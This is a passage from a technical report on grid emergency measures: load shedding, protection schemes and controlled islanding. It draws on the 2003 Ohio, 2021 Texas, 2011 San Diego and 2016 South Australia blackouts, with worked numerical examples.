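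The delay is much longer than the fraction of a second that UFLS allows. A short circuit lowers the voltage for miles around until circuit breakers isolate it, and motors then draw heavy current as they regain speed. A relay that reacted to every such dip would black out neighbourhoods after ordinary lightning strikes. But if the delay is too long, the voltage may collapse before the relays act.

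In 2003, North American rules required underfrequency load shedding (UFLS) but left undervoltage load shedding (UVLS) to each region or company. FirstEnergy, the utility that served Cleveland and Akron in Ohio, had no UVLS in that area.

### The blackout of August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines sagged into trees and disconnected at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. The power they had carried shifted to the smaller 138-kilovolt lines around Akron, which overloaded and began to fail. At 16:05:57 another large line, Sammis-Star, disconnected because its relay responded to heavy current and low voltage as if they were a short circuit. The failures then spread far beyond Ohio, and within about six minutes most of the affected area was dark. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

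The investigators modelled the effect of shedding load before the Sammis-Star line failed. In their model, cutting 1,500 MW in the Cleveland-Akron area would have raised the voltage at the Star substation from 90.8% to 95.9% of normal, just above the 95% they considered the safe minimum, and reduced the load on the line from 120% of its rating to about 101%. They concluded that such a cut, by operators or relays, could have averted the blackout. Elsewhere they wrote only that it "might have", which seems more accurate because the line would still have been slightly overloaded and others nearby were failing.

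The blackout eventually interrupted 61,800 MW, about 40 times the proposed cut. When the north-eastern grid broke apart, under-frequency relays shed roughly 25,000 MW, about 17 times the proposed cut, across Ohio, Michigan, Ontario, New York, New England and New Jersey. This came about five minutes too late to save the Sammis-Star line, and by then there were huge power swings. The investigators found that load shedding could not have prevented the cascade after the line was lost.

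UVLS would have needed suitable settings to help. At a voltage of 90.8%, a relay at Star would have operated with a threshold of 92% but not with one of 89%.

FirstEnergy's operators had more than 20 minutes between the third large line failure and the loss of Sammis-Star, and their written instructions allowed them to cut power to customers. They did not, mainly because they did not know they were in an emergency. Their alarm system had failed shortly after 14:00 without their noticing, and the control room had no wall map of the network that might have shown the missing lines. Neighbouring companies and a nuclear plant telephoned to report trouble, but the operators rarely shared the reports with one another and at first blamed other companies' networks. The shift supervisor did not tell a manager that they seemed to be losing the system until about 15:45, and FirstEnergy never declared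 an emergency.

Even with better information, FirstEnergy's operators might not have been able to shed enough load in time. The company had designed its shedding plan for generation shortages, in which staff have time to travel to substations and switch feeders in rotation, and it could open few of the necessary breakers remotely. The operators had never trained on a simulator for an event like this. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force also found that the amount of load to be cut grew rapidly as lines failed.

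The regional coordinator, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), could see only part of FirstEnergy's network and had no signed agreement giving it authority over the company. The investigators thought MISO should have ordered action anyway.

### Alert levels, shares and rotation

People can handle a shortage that develops over minutes or hours. As reserves shrink, the system operator (the body that balances the transmission grid in real time) uses up the measures that customers have agreed to, and only then orders outages. The table shows the steps that the operator in Texas, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), took in February 2021, as given in *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), a joint inquiry by the US energy regulator (FERC) and the reliability body (NERC).

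| Level | Trigger | Meaning | Time declared, 14–15 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Fast reserves below 3,000 MW | Companies should prepare | 11:32 p.m. |
| Watch | Below 2,500 MW | Shortage is getting closer | 12:10 a.m. |
| Emergency level 1 | Below 2,300 MW | ERCOT calls on customers paid to reduce demand | 12:15 a.m. |
| Emergency level 2 | Below 1,750 MW, or frequency stuck below 59.91 Hz | ERCOT calls on the remaining contracted customers | 1:07 a.m. |
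| Emergency level 3 | Below 1,430 MW | ERCOT orders cuts to ordinary customers | 1:20 a.m. |

The system operator decides how much load to shed and divides the total among the utilities, which choose the feeders to disconnect. In Texas, each utility's portion is based on its share of past peak demand. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid to the north of Texas, also gives each company a proportional share. This method is quick and looks fair between companies, but the operator usually does not know which streets will lose power or what the cut will disable.

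Utilities use rotating outages to spread the burden. They disconnect one group of feeders for perhaps half an hour or a few hours, then reconnect it and disconnect the next. The fraction of time each feeder spends without power equals the demand to be cut divided by the total demand in the rotation.

The share of demand available for rotating outages can be small. Utilities leave out feeders that supply hospitals, police stations or water works. They also try to leave out feeders with UFLS relays, because a feeder that is already off cannot be shed in a sudden emergency. In Texas, at least 25% of demand had to be on such relays. If protected customers' feeders carried another 40% (an invented figure), only 35% of demand would be left to rotate. Each of the remaining feeders would then be without power for about one hour in seven during a 5% cut, and four hours in every five during a 28% cut.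 Rotation would be impossible if the cut exceeded 35%.

### Texas, 15 February 2021

In mid-February 2021 an Arctic front brought temperatures as low as 6 °F (−14 °C) to Austin. Demand for heating pushed ERCOT's load to a winter record of 69,871 MW on the evening of the 14th. Meanwhile, instruments froze in power stations, ice formed on wind turbines, and gas supplies ran short. ERCOT could import only just over 1,000 MW from neighbouring grids.

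By 1:18 a.m. the remaining generators had so little spare capacity that the loss of a unit producing 133 MW, about 0.2% of supply, lowered the frequency by 0.03 Hz. Two minutes later ERCOT ordered the first outages.

| Time | Event | Total cut ordered | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | First order | 1,000 MW | 59.944 Hz |
| 1:26 a.m. | Frequency recovers | 1,000 MW | 60.001 Hz |
| 1:45 a.m. | Second order | 2,000 MW | 59.820 Hz |
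| 1:50 a.m. | Third order | 5,000 MW | 59.496 Hz |
| 1:51 a.m. | Generators' nine-minute timers start | 5,000 MW | Below 59.4 Hz |
| 1:54 a.m. | Lowest point | 5,000 MW | 59.304 Hz |
| 1:55 a.m. | Fourth order, then recovery past 59.4 Hz | 8,500 MW | 59.306, then 59.401 Hz |
| 2:00 a.m. | Fifth order | 10,500 MW | Rising |
| 2:02 a.m. | Frequency back to normal | 10,500 MW | Above 60.0 Hz |

ERCOT's rules allowed generators to disconnect after nine minutes at or below 59.4 Hz. The frequency stayed below that level for 4 minutes 23 seconds, so the operators had 4 minutes 37 seconds left. FERC and NERC estimate that about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected if the frequency had stayed that low for nine minutes, potentially blacking out the whole ERCOT grid.

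The automatic scheme might not have prevented this. Its first block, 5% of load, was set to operate at 59.3 Hz, so the frequency could stay between 59.3 and 59.4 Hz while the generators' timers ran and most of the UFLS relays did nothing. This is largely what happened, although about 276 MW of load disconnected at the lowest point because some relays treated 59.304 Hz as 59.3. If the timers had run out, and utilities had fitted relays to only the required 25% of load, the whole scheme would have covered about 15,000 MW at that hour's demand, which is less than the generation that was about to disconnect.

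ERCOT had enough inertia that night. Its spinning generators stored at least 254 gigawatt-seconds throughout the emergency, above the critical level of 94. Power stations failed one after another over many minutes, which gave people time to respond. Between 1:44 and 1:49 the frequency fell by about 0.001 Hz per second, about 600 times more slowly than in the 10% loss at the start of this report.

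With an average of 34,000 MW of generation unavailable for two days, ERCOT had to raise the cut to a peak of 20,000 MW by the evening of 15 February. It ordered the last of the load restored at 11:55 p.m. on the 17th. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died during the storm, most of them from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Load shedding did not cause every outage, because ice also brought down local lines.

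### Why the outages stopped rotating

Utilities had planned to rotate much smaller cuts. ERCOT's orders on 15 and 16 February came to between 14% and 28% of its peak load, and once utilities had set aside the UFLS feeders and the protected customers, they had too few others to exchange. Many homes therefore stayed dark while others never lost power. (Later studies examined who these Texans were.)

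Some utilities manually cut UFLS feeders to find enough load. This met the order but left less load for the relays to disconnect if another large power station had failed. Sparing those feeders kept the automatic defence intact but concentrated the outages on fewer people. More switches on smaller sections of feeder would ease this trade-off, because a utility could then keep a hospital connected without also protecting every house on its line.

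ERCOT had also cancelled its load-shedding drills for winter 2020 because of the pandemic. The effect of this is unclear, because a drill for an ordinary-sized cut would not have shown that 20,000 MW was too much to rotate.

### How the cuts reduced the gas supply

Gas-fired power stations depend on gas wells, compressors and processing plants, which often run on electricity. Most of the gas production and processing facilities that the inquiry surveyed were not on utilities' lists of critical customers. Gas companies had to apply to their utilities for that status. ERCOT set the amount of load to shed but did not choose which feeders to disconnect, and it had not expected its orders to interrupt the fuel supply. Texas has since changed its rules on critical gas facilities.

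Load shedding that cuts off fuel to generators creates a feedback loop. If every 1,000 MW of shedding disabled another 100 MW of generation, operators would eventually have to shed about 1,110 MW to cover an original shortage of 1,000 MW.

Nobody knows how much load shedding contributed to the decline in gas production in Texas, because storm damage and load shedding cut power to gas facilities at the same time. FERC and NERC say only that shedding "partially contributed". Their figures suggest shedding was far from the main cause. Freezing and other weather problems accounted for 58% of the lost production over the whole event, and loss of power from any cause for 23.5%. Among gas-fired generating units with fuel problems, 60% already had them before load shedding began.

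On 17 February, the worst day, gas production was 71% below its level at the start of the month. Loss of power explained about 21% of the decline, so power failures of every kind removed about 15% of normal production. This is a rough upper limit on the production lost to load shedding, which can have caused only part of those failures. A loss of that size could still be serious for a grid with no reserves. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations, which utilities normally try to spare.

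### Neighbours, imports and published timetables

The same storm hit SPP and the southern part of MISO, but both could import power from the east, where the weather was milder. Their combined imports reached nearly 13,000 MW. SPP cut at most 2,718 MW of load, and its cuts lasted a little over four hours in total, compared with nearly three days in Texas.

Those imports strained the transmission lines, and MISO had to shed load in particular places. Early on 15 February, after ice had disabled two lines, it ordered cuts of 800 MW in eastern Texas, because only a cut there would relieve the overloads. The next morning it lost a critical line and curtailed about 4,300 MW of SPP's imports to protect the rest of its network. That left SPP short of power, and it had to shed load among its own customers.

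Imports also helped North America through the winter of 2025/26. *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC and NERC found that better preparation and transfers between regions played key roles in avoiding planned blackouts during bitter cold in early 2026. Avoiding those blackouts spared customers more than any change to a disconnection scheme could have.

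South Africa was short of electricity for years, and Eskom, its state power company, made rotating outages routine. Eskom announces a stage, and each stage adds up to 1,000 MW to the cut, so stage 4 means up to 4,000 MW. Timetables published in advance show each neighbourhood when it will lose power. At stage 1 a typical area loses power up to three times in four days, for two hours at a time. At stage 4 it loses power up to 12 times, or up to a quarter of the time.

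A timetable lets a clinic charge its batteries and a bakery move its shift. Texans could not plan this way when their power went off at two in the morning with no indication of when it would return. But Eskom could publish timetables because it usually saw the shortage coming and the cuts were small enough to rotate. A timetable would have helped little in Texas once rotation had failed. Timetables also don't help people who cannot afford a battery, and even orderly cuts do lasting damage when they happen on most days of the year, as Eskom's did in 2023.

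### What judgement adds and what delay costs

Operators can act on information that frequency and voltage relays don't receive. On 15 February 2021, MISO could have begun curtailing SPP's imports at 4:17 a.m. under its normal procedure. Its operators knew that SPP and ERCOT were in trouble, so they held off until 7:30 and worked with PJM, their eastern neighbour, to relieve the congested lines another way. Two utilities in SPP's area contacted gas companies before cutting feeders, and either spared the companies or checked that they had their own generators.

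Operators can also correct a cut that turns out to be too large. ERCOT's frequency overshot slightly, to 60.09 Hz, and by 2:30 a.m. its operators had ordered 1,500 MW of load restored.

The delay in Texas nearly caused far more harm than these adjustments prevented. Between 1:35 and 1:49 a.m. the grid lost more than 3,200 MW of generation, while the operators ordered only 1,000 MW of additional cuts. A larger order at 1:40 would probably have kept the frequency above 59.4 Hz. This was harder to see at the time, because the frequency had been back at 60 Hz at 1:26 and nobody could know how many more power stations would fail. Cutting 3,000 MW on a guess would have left hundreds of thousands of homes without power on a freezing night, perhaps unnecessarily.

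Automatic shedding suits emergencies that develop faster than people can respond, while operators are better placed to manage a long shortage. The difficult cases fall between the two, as in Ohio, where 20 minutes would have been ample for a relay but was too short for operators who had lost their alarms. Operators who cut power too early can also see whom they harmed, but may never be able to prove that they prevented anything worse. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force therefore recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines.

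## Special protection schemes that act on a detected event

In a special protection scheme, engineers work out in advance what a particular failure will do to the grid and program the response. North American rules use the term "remedial action scheme", and many engineers say "system integrity protection scheme". Vaiman (2013) treats the terms as equivalent. Unlike an ordinary relay, which isolates a faulty line, a special protection scheme disconnects healthy equipment, and customers with no fault near them, because the rest of the grid cannot keep operating with them connected.

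Malmer, Samuelsson and colleagues (2025), in *System Integrity Protection Schemes in the Nordics*, distinguish event-based schemes, triggered by a discrete event such as a circuit breaker opening, from response-based schemes, triggered by a measured quantity such as frequency or voltage. UFLS is response-based by this definition. An event-based scheme is faster because it doesn't have to wait for the frequency to fall, but it can only respond to failures specified in advance. A response-based scheme can respond to a failure nobody anticipated, provided there is still time to act once the measurement has changed.

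### From study to reset

Planners first run offline simulations to check whether the grid would survive each failure on the list at many levels of demand and power transfer. Where it would not, they look for the smallest action that would save it and enter that action in an arming table.

Arming means selecting the equipment that will trip if the failure happens. The right selection changes through the day, since a cut that saves a region importing heavily at 6 p.m. would be far too large at 3 a.m. In Tasmania, a scheme automatically arms blocks of load and generating units to match the flow on Basslink, the undersea cable to the mainland. Statnett, the Norwegian grid operator, has hundreds of schemes and does much of the arming by hand. Malmer and colleagues report that Statnett changes the schemes' settings about 2,000 times a year.

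When a line trips, its breakers signal that they are open, and the controller looks up the action armed for that event. It then sends trip signals to substations that may be hundreds of kilometres away, usually over two separate communication routes. Breakers there open within a fraction of a second.

After the scheme operates, it has to be blocked from operating again until operators have reset it. Operators reconnect customers as generation becomes available. They also need new arming values, because the old ones were based on a network that included the lost line.

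### A worked example

Suppose a region called South uses 3,000 MW, generates 2,100 MW and imports the remaining 900 MW from a region called North over two parallel lines, the only links between the regions. A bushfire trips both lines, leaving South 900 MW short and North with 900 MW of surplus generation.

If South's rotors store 6 GWs of energy, its frequency starts to fall at 900 × 50 / (2 × 6,000) = 3.75 Hz per second. The ten-step UFLS scheme from the earlier example would cut 150 MW per step here. The frequency would pass the first threshold after 0.27 seconds and reach 48.44 Hz before the first breaker opened. By the time the disconnected load matched the deficit, nine steps would have triggered, so UFLS would disconnect 1,350 MW to cover a shortage of 900 MW.

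A special protection scheme can do better. If batteries in South can supply 150 MW almost immediately, the scheme has to trip 900 − 150 = 750 MW of load there. If generators in North can reduce their output by 300 MW before the frequency rises too far, the scheme has to trip 900 − 300 = 600 MW of generation there. Repeating these subtractions for other transfers gives the arming table.

| Transfer before the failure | Load to trip in South | Generation to trip in North |
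|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 0 | 0 |
| 300 MW | 150 MW | 0 |
| 600 MW | 450 MW | 300 MW |
| 900 MW | 750 MW | 600 MW |

If the whole sequence takes 150 ms, South's frequency stops falling at 49.44 Hz and no UFLS relay operates. In practice the cut would be slightly larger than the table's figure, because feeders come in fixed sizes. With blocks of 320, 260, 190 and 140 MW, the smallest cut that would cover 750 MW is 770 MW.

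If a weaker third line that can carry 250 MW also joins the regions, the whole 900 MW would shift onto it and overload it unless the scheme acts. South now needs to trip only 900 − 250 − 150 = 500 MW of load, but North has to trip 650 MW of generation, more than before. This is because the two regions still share one frequency, and if the scheme keeps it steady, North's generators get no signal to reduce their output.

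An out-of-date table is dangerous because it can make the scheme shed too much load. If the transfer drops to 300 MW while the scheme is still armed for 900 MW, the scheme would respond to losing the lines by tripping 750 MW of load to cover a 300 MW shortage.

### Failing to act and acting without need

A scheme can fail to operate when it is needed, or it can operate when nothing is wrong. Engineers call resistance to the first failure "dependability" and resistance to the second "security", and improving one tends to worsen the other.

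Suppose a detector has a 1% chance of failing when both lines trip, and a 1% chance each year of reporting a trip that never happened. With two independent detectors, either of which can trigger the scheme, the chance of failing to act drops to 0.01%, but the chance of acting needlessly rises to about 2% a year. If both must agree, the figures swap. With three detectors, any two of which must agree, both figures are about 0.03%. These figures assume that the detectors fail independently, but a wrong entry in the arming table would defeat all three.

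Which two-detector design is better depends on how often the lines fail and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If both lines trip together once in 20 years, letting either detector trigger the scheme is better as long as a blackout does more than 20 times the harm of an unneeded trip. In the example, cutting 750 MW for half an hour deprives customers of 375 MWh. A blackout of all 3,000 MW for eight hours would deprive them of 24,000 MWh, or 64 times as much, so this design is clearly better. The calculation does not hold if the unneeded trip is large enough to start its own cascade.

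Malmer and colleagues surveyed and interviewed the five Nordic transmission operators, two Swedish regional network companies and two industry firms. They found support for this preference in the literature and from DNV, a consultancy, which suggested that failing to operate is generally worse than operating needlessly. The Swedish and Finnish operators worried about both outcomes. An old scheme may do either after the grid has changed, and Fingrid, the Finnish operator, was dismantling one in the north that no longer suited the system.

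Few of those surveyed estimated the probabilities before installing a scheme, and only Energinet, the Danish operator, said it did a cost-benefit analysis. This suggests that most operators strike the balance by engineering judgement. The survey recorded opinions and practices but did not count failures or unneeded trips, so it cannot show whether the preference is right.

### San Diego, September 2011

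On the afternoon of 8 September 2011, a 500-kilovolt line bringing power from Arizona to southern California tripped. It was 86 °F (30 °C) in San Diego, which was importing almost half of its 4,300 MW load, according to *San Diego Blackout Presentation* (2023). Much of the lost line's power shifted to Path 44, the other main route into the city. Layton, in a training course on the blackout, describes Path 44 as five 230-kilovolt lines running south from the San Onofre nuclear plant.

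A separation scheme at San Onofre was set to disconnect San Diego from the Los Angeles side if the current on Path 44 passed 8,000 amps. Over ten minutes, transformers, lines and generators east of San Diego tripped one after another, and each loss pushed more power onto Path 44. *Sequence of Events* (2012), a fact sheet on the blackout, lists the current as 7,800 amps shortly before the end of that period.

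When a line in the Imperial Valley tripped, part of the valley's network began to draw its power from San Diego's system through a single connection, the S Line. The S Line's own remedial action scheme made things worse by tripping generation at Imperial Valley that had been helping to supply San Diego. It then tripped the S Line itself. The current on Path 44 rose as high as 9,500 amps, and the San Onofre scheme opened the lines.

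This left an island of San Diego, the Mexican state of Baja California and the area around Yuma, Arizona. At normal voltage, 8,000 amps on 230-kilovolt lines corresponds to nearly 3,200 megavolt-amperes (MVA), the combined measure of real and reactive power. The companies supplying the island lost about 6,800 MW of load in total, according to figures from FERC (2012). Separation may therefore have removed nearly half the island's supply, although the voltage was sagging and some of the flow was reactive power. The main western UFLS plan covers only about 31% of load. Load shedding operated, but the island collapsed within seconds.

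An 11-minute disturbance left about 2.7 million customers without power, according to the *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012). Some waited up to 12 hours for power to return. Sewage pumping stations also lost power, and the resulting spills closed beaches, according to NERC's *September 2011 Southwest Blackout Event*.

The San Onofre scheme worked as designed, since the current had passed its threshold. The problem was the design, which relieved overloaded lines by disconnecting them without cutting a matching amount of load on the far side. The current exceeded the 8,000-amp threshold by at most 1,500 amps, or about 600 MVA. Tripping about 600 MW of load in San Diego, less than a tenth of the load eventually lost, might have kept the current below the threshold. This is a rough estimate, and other equipment might have gone on failing.

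*San Diego Blackout Presentation* reports that neither the California grid operator nor WECC, then the region's reliability coordinator, knew that the automatic scheme existed, so they could hardly have planned around its threshold. They had no reason to treat 7,800 amps as significant, although it was only 2.5% below the level that would trigger separation.

### Review and testing under PRC-012

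NERC had written standards for reviewing such schemes before 2011, but they left details for the regions to fill in. As with load shedding, the federal regulator ruled the unfinished standards unenforceable, according to Henneberg and Erwin in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*. The replacement, NERC's *PRC-012-2*, requires an owner to submit a new or changed scheme to the reliability coordinator for review before putting it into service. The coordinator must also keep a database of schemes, so it should now know about schemes like San Onofre's.

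Planners must re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years, and check that it still solves the problem it was built for and does not interact badly with other schemes. They also have to consider what happens when one component of the scheme breaks, and the standard covers both kinds of failure:

- If the broken component makes the scheme operate when it should not, the grid must stay stable, without cascading or exceeding its limits on voltage and line loading.
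- If the component breaks just when the scheme is needed, the grid must still perform as well as the rules require for that event. In practice this usually means duplicating equipment.

NERC relaxes these requirements for "limited impact" schemes, meaning those that cannot cause or contribute to a cascade or voltage collapse, even if they fail or operate by mistake. Owners must test most schemes at least every six years and limited-impact schemes at least every twelve. After any operation or failure to operate, they have 120 days to analyse what happened.

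The single-component rule would not have caught the fault in San Diego, where no component of the scheme broke. The five-year evaluation is a better safeguard against that kind of fault, but only if planners simulate the right sequence of failures. Six years is also a long time between tests for equipment whose settings may change every day.

### South Australia, September 2016

Only a few lines join South Australia to the rest of Australia's eastern grid, and in 2016 the state relied on one alternating-current link, the Heywood interconnector to Victoria. That February, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) and ElectraNet, which owns the state's transmission network, published *Renewable Energy Integration in South Australia*. It warned that frequency would change faster if the state were cut off, because wind and solar power were displacing conventional generators.

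On 28 September a violent storm brought down transmission lines. Three lines tripped, and the faults caused a series of voltage dips. Nine wind farms were set to ride through only a limited number of dips in quick succession, and together they cut their output by 456 MW. Extra power flowed automatically from Victoria through the Heywood interconnector to make up the difference. About 700 ms after the last wind farm reduced its output, the flow grew so large that a special protection scheme disconnected the interconnector, as ABC News' *AEMO releases final report into SA blackout* (2017) reported.

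The state lost roughly 900 MW of imports at once, almost half its demand, and its grid frequency fell at around 6 Hz per second. At that rate, frequency drops from 49 to 47.5 Hz in a quarter of a second, about as long as a UFLS relay and breaker need to disconnect a single block of load. The whole state lost power, affecting about 850,000 customers.

As in San Diego, a scheme had separated an importing region from its supply and left UFLS to correct the shortfall. ElectraNet therefore built one that would act while the interconnector was still connected, and commissioned it in December 2017. Its first stage signalled batteries to inject power when the flow through Heywood became dangerous. The second cut about 200 MW of load, and only the third separated the state. The scheme was response-based because its triggers were electrical measurements at the interconnector, though people often describe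 it as a response to a specific event.

AEMO's *System security and reliability in relation to Project EnergyConnect* (2026) describes a lower likelihood of islanding as a key benefit of South Australia's second alternating-current interconnector, which runs to New South Wales. But if one link fails while both are heavily loaded, the power swing can make the other unstable. In 2019 a South Australian social-services council complained that the plans gave "very little" detail on how a protection scheme would handle this, according to the energy regulator's ruling, AER's *Determination on RIT-T dispute* (2019). In response to the wider concern, AEMO (2019) said that such a scheme needs careful design but that its cost is immaterial compared with that of the interconnector, then priced at A$1.53 billion.

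The newer scheme combines both kinds of trigger. Norris, Khan and colleagues describe its event-based part in *Enhancing South Australia's Grid Resilience Through Synchrophasor Measurements*. This part detects open breakers at the ends of the interconnector lines. If a whole interconnector trips, the scheme cuts load or generation by an amount based on the flow about five seconds earlier, to avoid using readings that the disturbance has already distorted.

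The response-based part uses synchrophasors, sensors that measure voltage waveforms at distant places against a common clock. If the waveforms in South Australia drift too far from those in the neighbouring states, the links are under strain. At a first threshold the scheme changes the output of batteries, and at a second it trips load or generators. It also estimates how much power the state is missing from the interconnector flow. Because that flow takes about a second to reach its peak after a generator fails, the scheme corrects it using inertia and the rate of change of frequency, much as adaptive UFLS does.

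The designers put dependability first by making a trip signal from either of two control sites sufficient, with each site receiving data from 28 sensors. To limit unneeded trips, engineers run simulated disturbances through the logic and set the thresholds between the cases that must trigger it and those that must not. They then test whether the action stabilizes a simulated grid. These tests cover far more cases than any live trial could, but their reliability depends on the accuracy of the simulation model.

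### More schemes, more interactions

Grid companies like these schemes partly because they are cheaper than new lines. Two identical parallel lines can normally run at only about half their capacity, so that one can carry everything if the other fails. A second scheme in Tasmania cuts generation when a line trips, which lets such pairs run at up to 95% of their thermal rating. AEMO's *2025 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2025) says both Tasmanian schemes have operated successfully for years. But the spare capacity that once covered a line failure is now in everyday use, so the grid depends on the scheme instead.

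The same draft report describes the growing number of schemes as a risk in itself. Schemes that share inputs or sit close together can trigger one another, as the S Line and San Onofre schemes did in 2011, and a scheme that operates by mistake can disconnect more generation than the reserves are meant to cover. There are 45 possible pairs among 10 schemes and 4,950 among 100. Most pairs are too far apart to interact, but planners have to identify those that could.

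AEMO found several gaps that make this harder. Its design guidelines for schemes were not binding, documentation varied between projects, and some control-room tools did not show whether a scheme was armed. It proposed mandatory requirements for design, modelling and testing, and a limit on how much load or generation a single scheme may trip. In the final version that July, AEMO raised the risk to second of four priorities (AEMO, *2025 GPSRR Final Consultation Report*, 2025).

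The incidents AEMO cites support its case less strongly than the changes in the grid do. In February 2024, for example, the loss of two lines in Victoria led to the loss of another 2,690 MW of generation, but AEMO attributes this to generators' protection settings and does not describe special schemes interfering with one another. Among the changes in the grid, the new interconnector alone required engineers to design and commission schemes across three states, according to *Managing South Australia's power system under non-credible contingencies with two AC interconnectors* (2026).

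Nordic operators have similar worries. E.ON, which runs regional networks in Sweden, does not currently want special schemes in the meshed parts of its grid, where power can take several routes. It fears race conditions, in which the outcome depends on which scheme operates first. Malmer and colleagues add that old schemes can accumulate because companies may hesitate to remove a poorly documented one in case it still does something vital.

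By July 2026 AEMO had become more selective about using these schemes. Its *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* recommends a scheme for a danger that is present much of the time, but only if the scheme is simple and unlikely to misfire or interact with other schemes. For dangers that arise on a few days a year, the report suggests running the grid more cautiously on those days. AEMO has already done this in South Australia by limiting flows on the interconnector during destructive winds. Customers pay for more expensive local generation during the winds, but importing less power means less load has to be shed if the interconnector fails.

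## Splitting the grid on purpose

The schemes in San Diego and South Australia both cut a region off from power it could not replace. Controlled islanding is meant to avoid this by splitting a grid along chosen lines into parts that can each keep running. Operators want the option because some disturbances would otherwise split the grid in a worse place.

### How generators fall out of step

Even when generators turn in step, those in an exporting region run slightly ahead of those in an importing one. Engineers measure the lead as an angle, δ, between the voltages in the two regions. If the lines between them have no resistance, they carry

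P = P_max sin δ

where P_max falls as the reactance of the lines rises. Suppose two identical lines have a combined P_max of 1,000 MW and carry 600 MW, which puts the angle at about 37°. If one line trips, P_max drops to 500 MW, and no angle lets the remaining line carry 600 MW. The exporting region's turbines keep driving their rotors as hard as before, so those rotors speed up while the ones in the importing region slow down. Beyond 90°, a wider angle means the line carries even less, and the surplus grows. The two groups have lost synchronism. One gains whole turns on the other, and power surges back and forth between them.

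The surges can damage generators, and they also make relays disconnect healthy lines. *Power-Swing Blocking and Out-of-Step Tripping Scheme Using the Swing Center Voltage* (Johansson, Xing and colleagues, 2026) explains why mathematically. If both regions have the same voltage E and their phase angles differ by δ, the voltage at the electrical midpoint between them is E cos(δ/2), which is half of normal at 120° and zero at 180°. A distance relay, a common form of protection on transmission lines, divides voltage by current to estimate how far away a short circuit is. Near the midpoint, as δ approaches 180°, it measures almost no voltage and a heavy current, just as it would during a real short circuit, so it disconnects the line.

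An uncontrolled split tends to happen where the voltage sinks lowest. That location depends on voltages and reactances, so supply will match demand on each side only by luck. A city may end up on one side and the power stations that serve it on the other. The city's frequency then falls too fast for load shedding to stop it, while the generators at the power stations speed up until they disconnect.

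### Choosing the moment

To split a grid on purpose, planners have to decide when to do it, which lines to open, and what to shed in each part afterwards.

Splitting the grid too early interrupts power flows it could have kept, while waiting too long means lines and generators have already been lost. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, a survey of ways to control a grid by switching its lines, define the moment to split as the "point of no return", after which only islanding can prevent collapse. This point is hard to recognise because a swing that will recover can look much like one that will not until the angle is already wide. Some methods use decision trees to recognise dangerous conditions, and others track the rotors using synchrophasors. *A New Index based on Power Splitting Indices for Predicting Proper Time* (2023) presents an index based on a pattern that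 precedes an uncontrolled split, in which generators within each group move more closely together while the groups drift apart.

Much of the research takes the timing of the split as given. Trodden, Bukhsh and colleagues (2013), in *Optimization-based Islanding of Power Networks using Piecewise Linear AC Power Flow*, design islands in detail but leave open what evidence should trigger the split, which they call a complex question. Han and colleagues simulate islanding on a standard 39-node test network, where a short circuit lasting 0.4 seconds makes the generators lose synchronism. Half a second after the short circuit clears, five lines open and divide the network into three islands, and the generators within each island regain synchronism. This is good evidence that a well-placed split can work, but the simulation used a preset time for the split.

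### Choosing the lines

The choice of lines is a problem of dividing up a graph. Each substation is a node, and x_i is the island that node i belongs to. One version minimises the power flow that the split interrupts:

minimise Σ w_ij · [x_i ≠ x_j]

Here w_ij is the power on the line between nodes i and j before the split, and the bracket equals 1 if the two ends fall in different islands and 0 otherwise. *SPLIT-Q* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this version. It requires generators that swing together to stay in the same island, and those that swing apart to be in different ones. Every island must also be connected and contain both generation and load.

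The other version, which Han and colleagues present, minimises the load that must be shed:

minimise Σ (D_i − d_i)

D_i is the demand at node i before the split and d_i is the demand still served afterwards. Supply must equal demand in every island, and no generator or line may exceed its limits.

The two objectives are related because an island's shortage cannot exceed the power it was importing over the lines that opened. If the rest of the network holds up, the load to be shed is therefore no greater than the interrupted flow. Interrupting less flow also disturbs the generators less. The load actually shed can be far below this limit, because reserves may cover the shortage and flows in opposite directions may cancel out. The limit no longer holds if lines inside an island overload, so *PACE-QAOA* (2026), which minimises interrupted flow, checks its finished islands with a power-flow calculation.

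Both versions need to know which generators swing together. The usual method is slow coherency. It starts from the swing equation for every generator, simplified for small movements:

d²(Δδ)/dt² = A Δδ

Δδ lists how far each rotor has moved from its normal angle, and the matrix A combines the generators' inertia with the strength of the electrical links between them. The eigenvectors of A are the patterns in which the rotors can swing, and the eigenvalues determine how fast each swing is. Suppose four generators of equal inertia form two pairs, and the link within each pair is ten times as strong as any link between the pairs. The slowest swing has the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), with one pair moving against the other, and takes about 2.3 times as long as a swing within a pair. Generators with similar entries in the slow patterns form a group, and the weak links between groups are the natural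 places to split the grid.

These groups depend little on where a fault occurs, so planners can work them out in advance. But the groups can shift as power stations start and stop, and a boundary that works well for the rotors may be poor in other respects. Trodden and colleagues cite a study in which splitting the 39-node network by slow coherency left its largest generator in an island with no load.

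### A six-node example

Suppose one pair of generators is at nodes 1 and 2 in the west and the other is at nodes 5 and 6 in the east, with cities at nodes 3 and 4 between them.

| Node | Generation | Load |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 MW | 0 |
| 2 | 300 MW | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 600 MW |
| 4 | 0 | 250 MW |
| 5 | 200 MW | 100 MW |
| 6 | 250 MW | 200 MW |

Node 3 receives 400 MW from node 1 and 300 MW from node 2, and passes 100 MW on to node 4. Node 4 also receives 100 MW from node 5 and 50 MW from node 6. Lines 1–2 and 5–6 connect the generators within each pair and carry almost no power. The western generators have 200 MW of fast reserve and the eastern ones have none. Every line has spare capacity.

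The western and eastern generators are losing synchronism and have to be separated. Only three splits do this and leave each island connected.

| Lines opened | Flow interrupted | West | East | Load shed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
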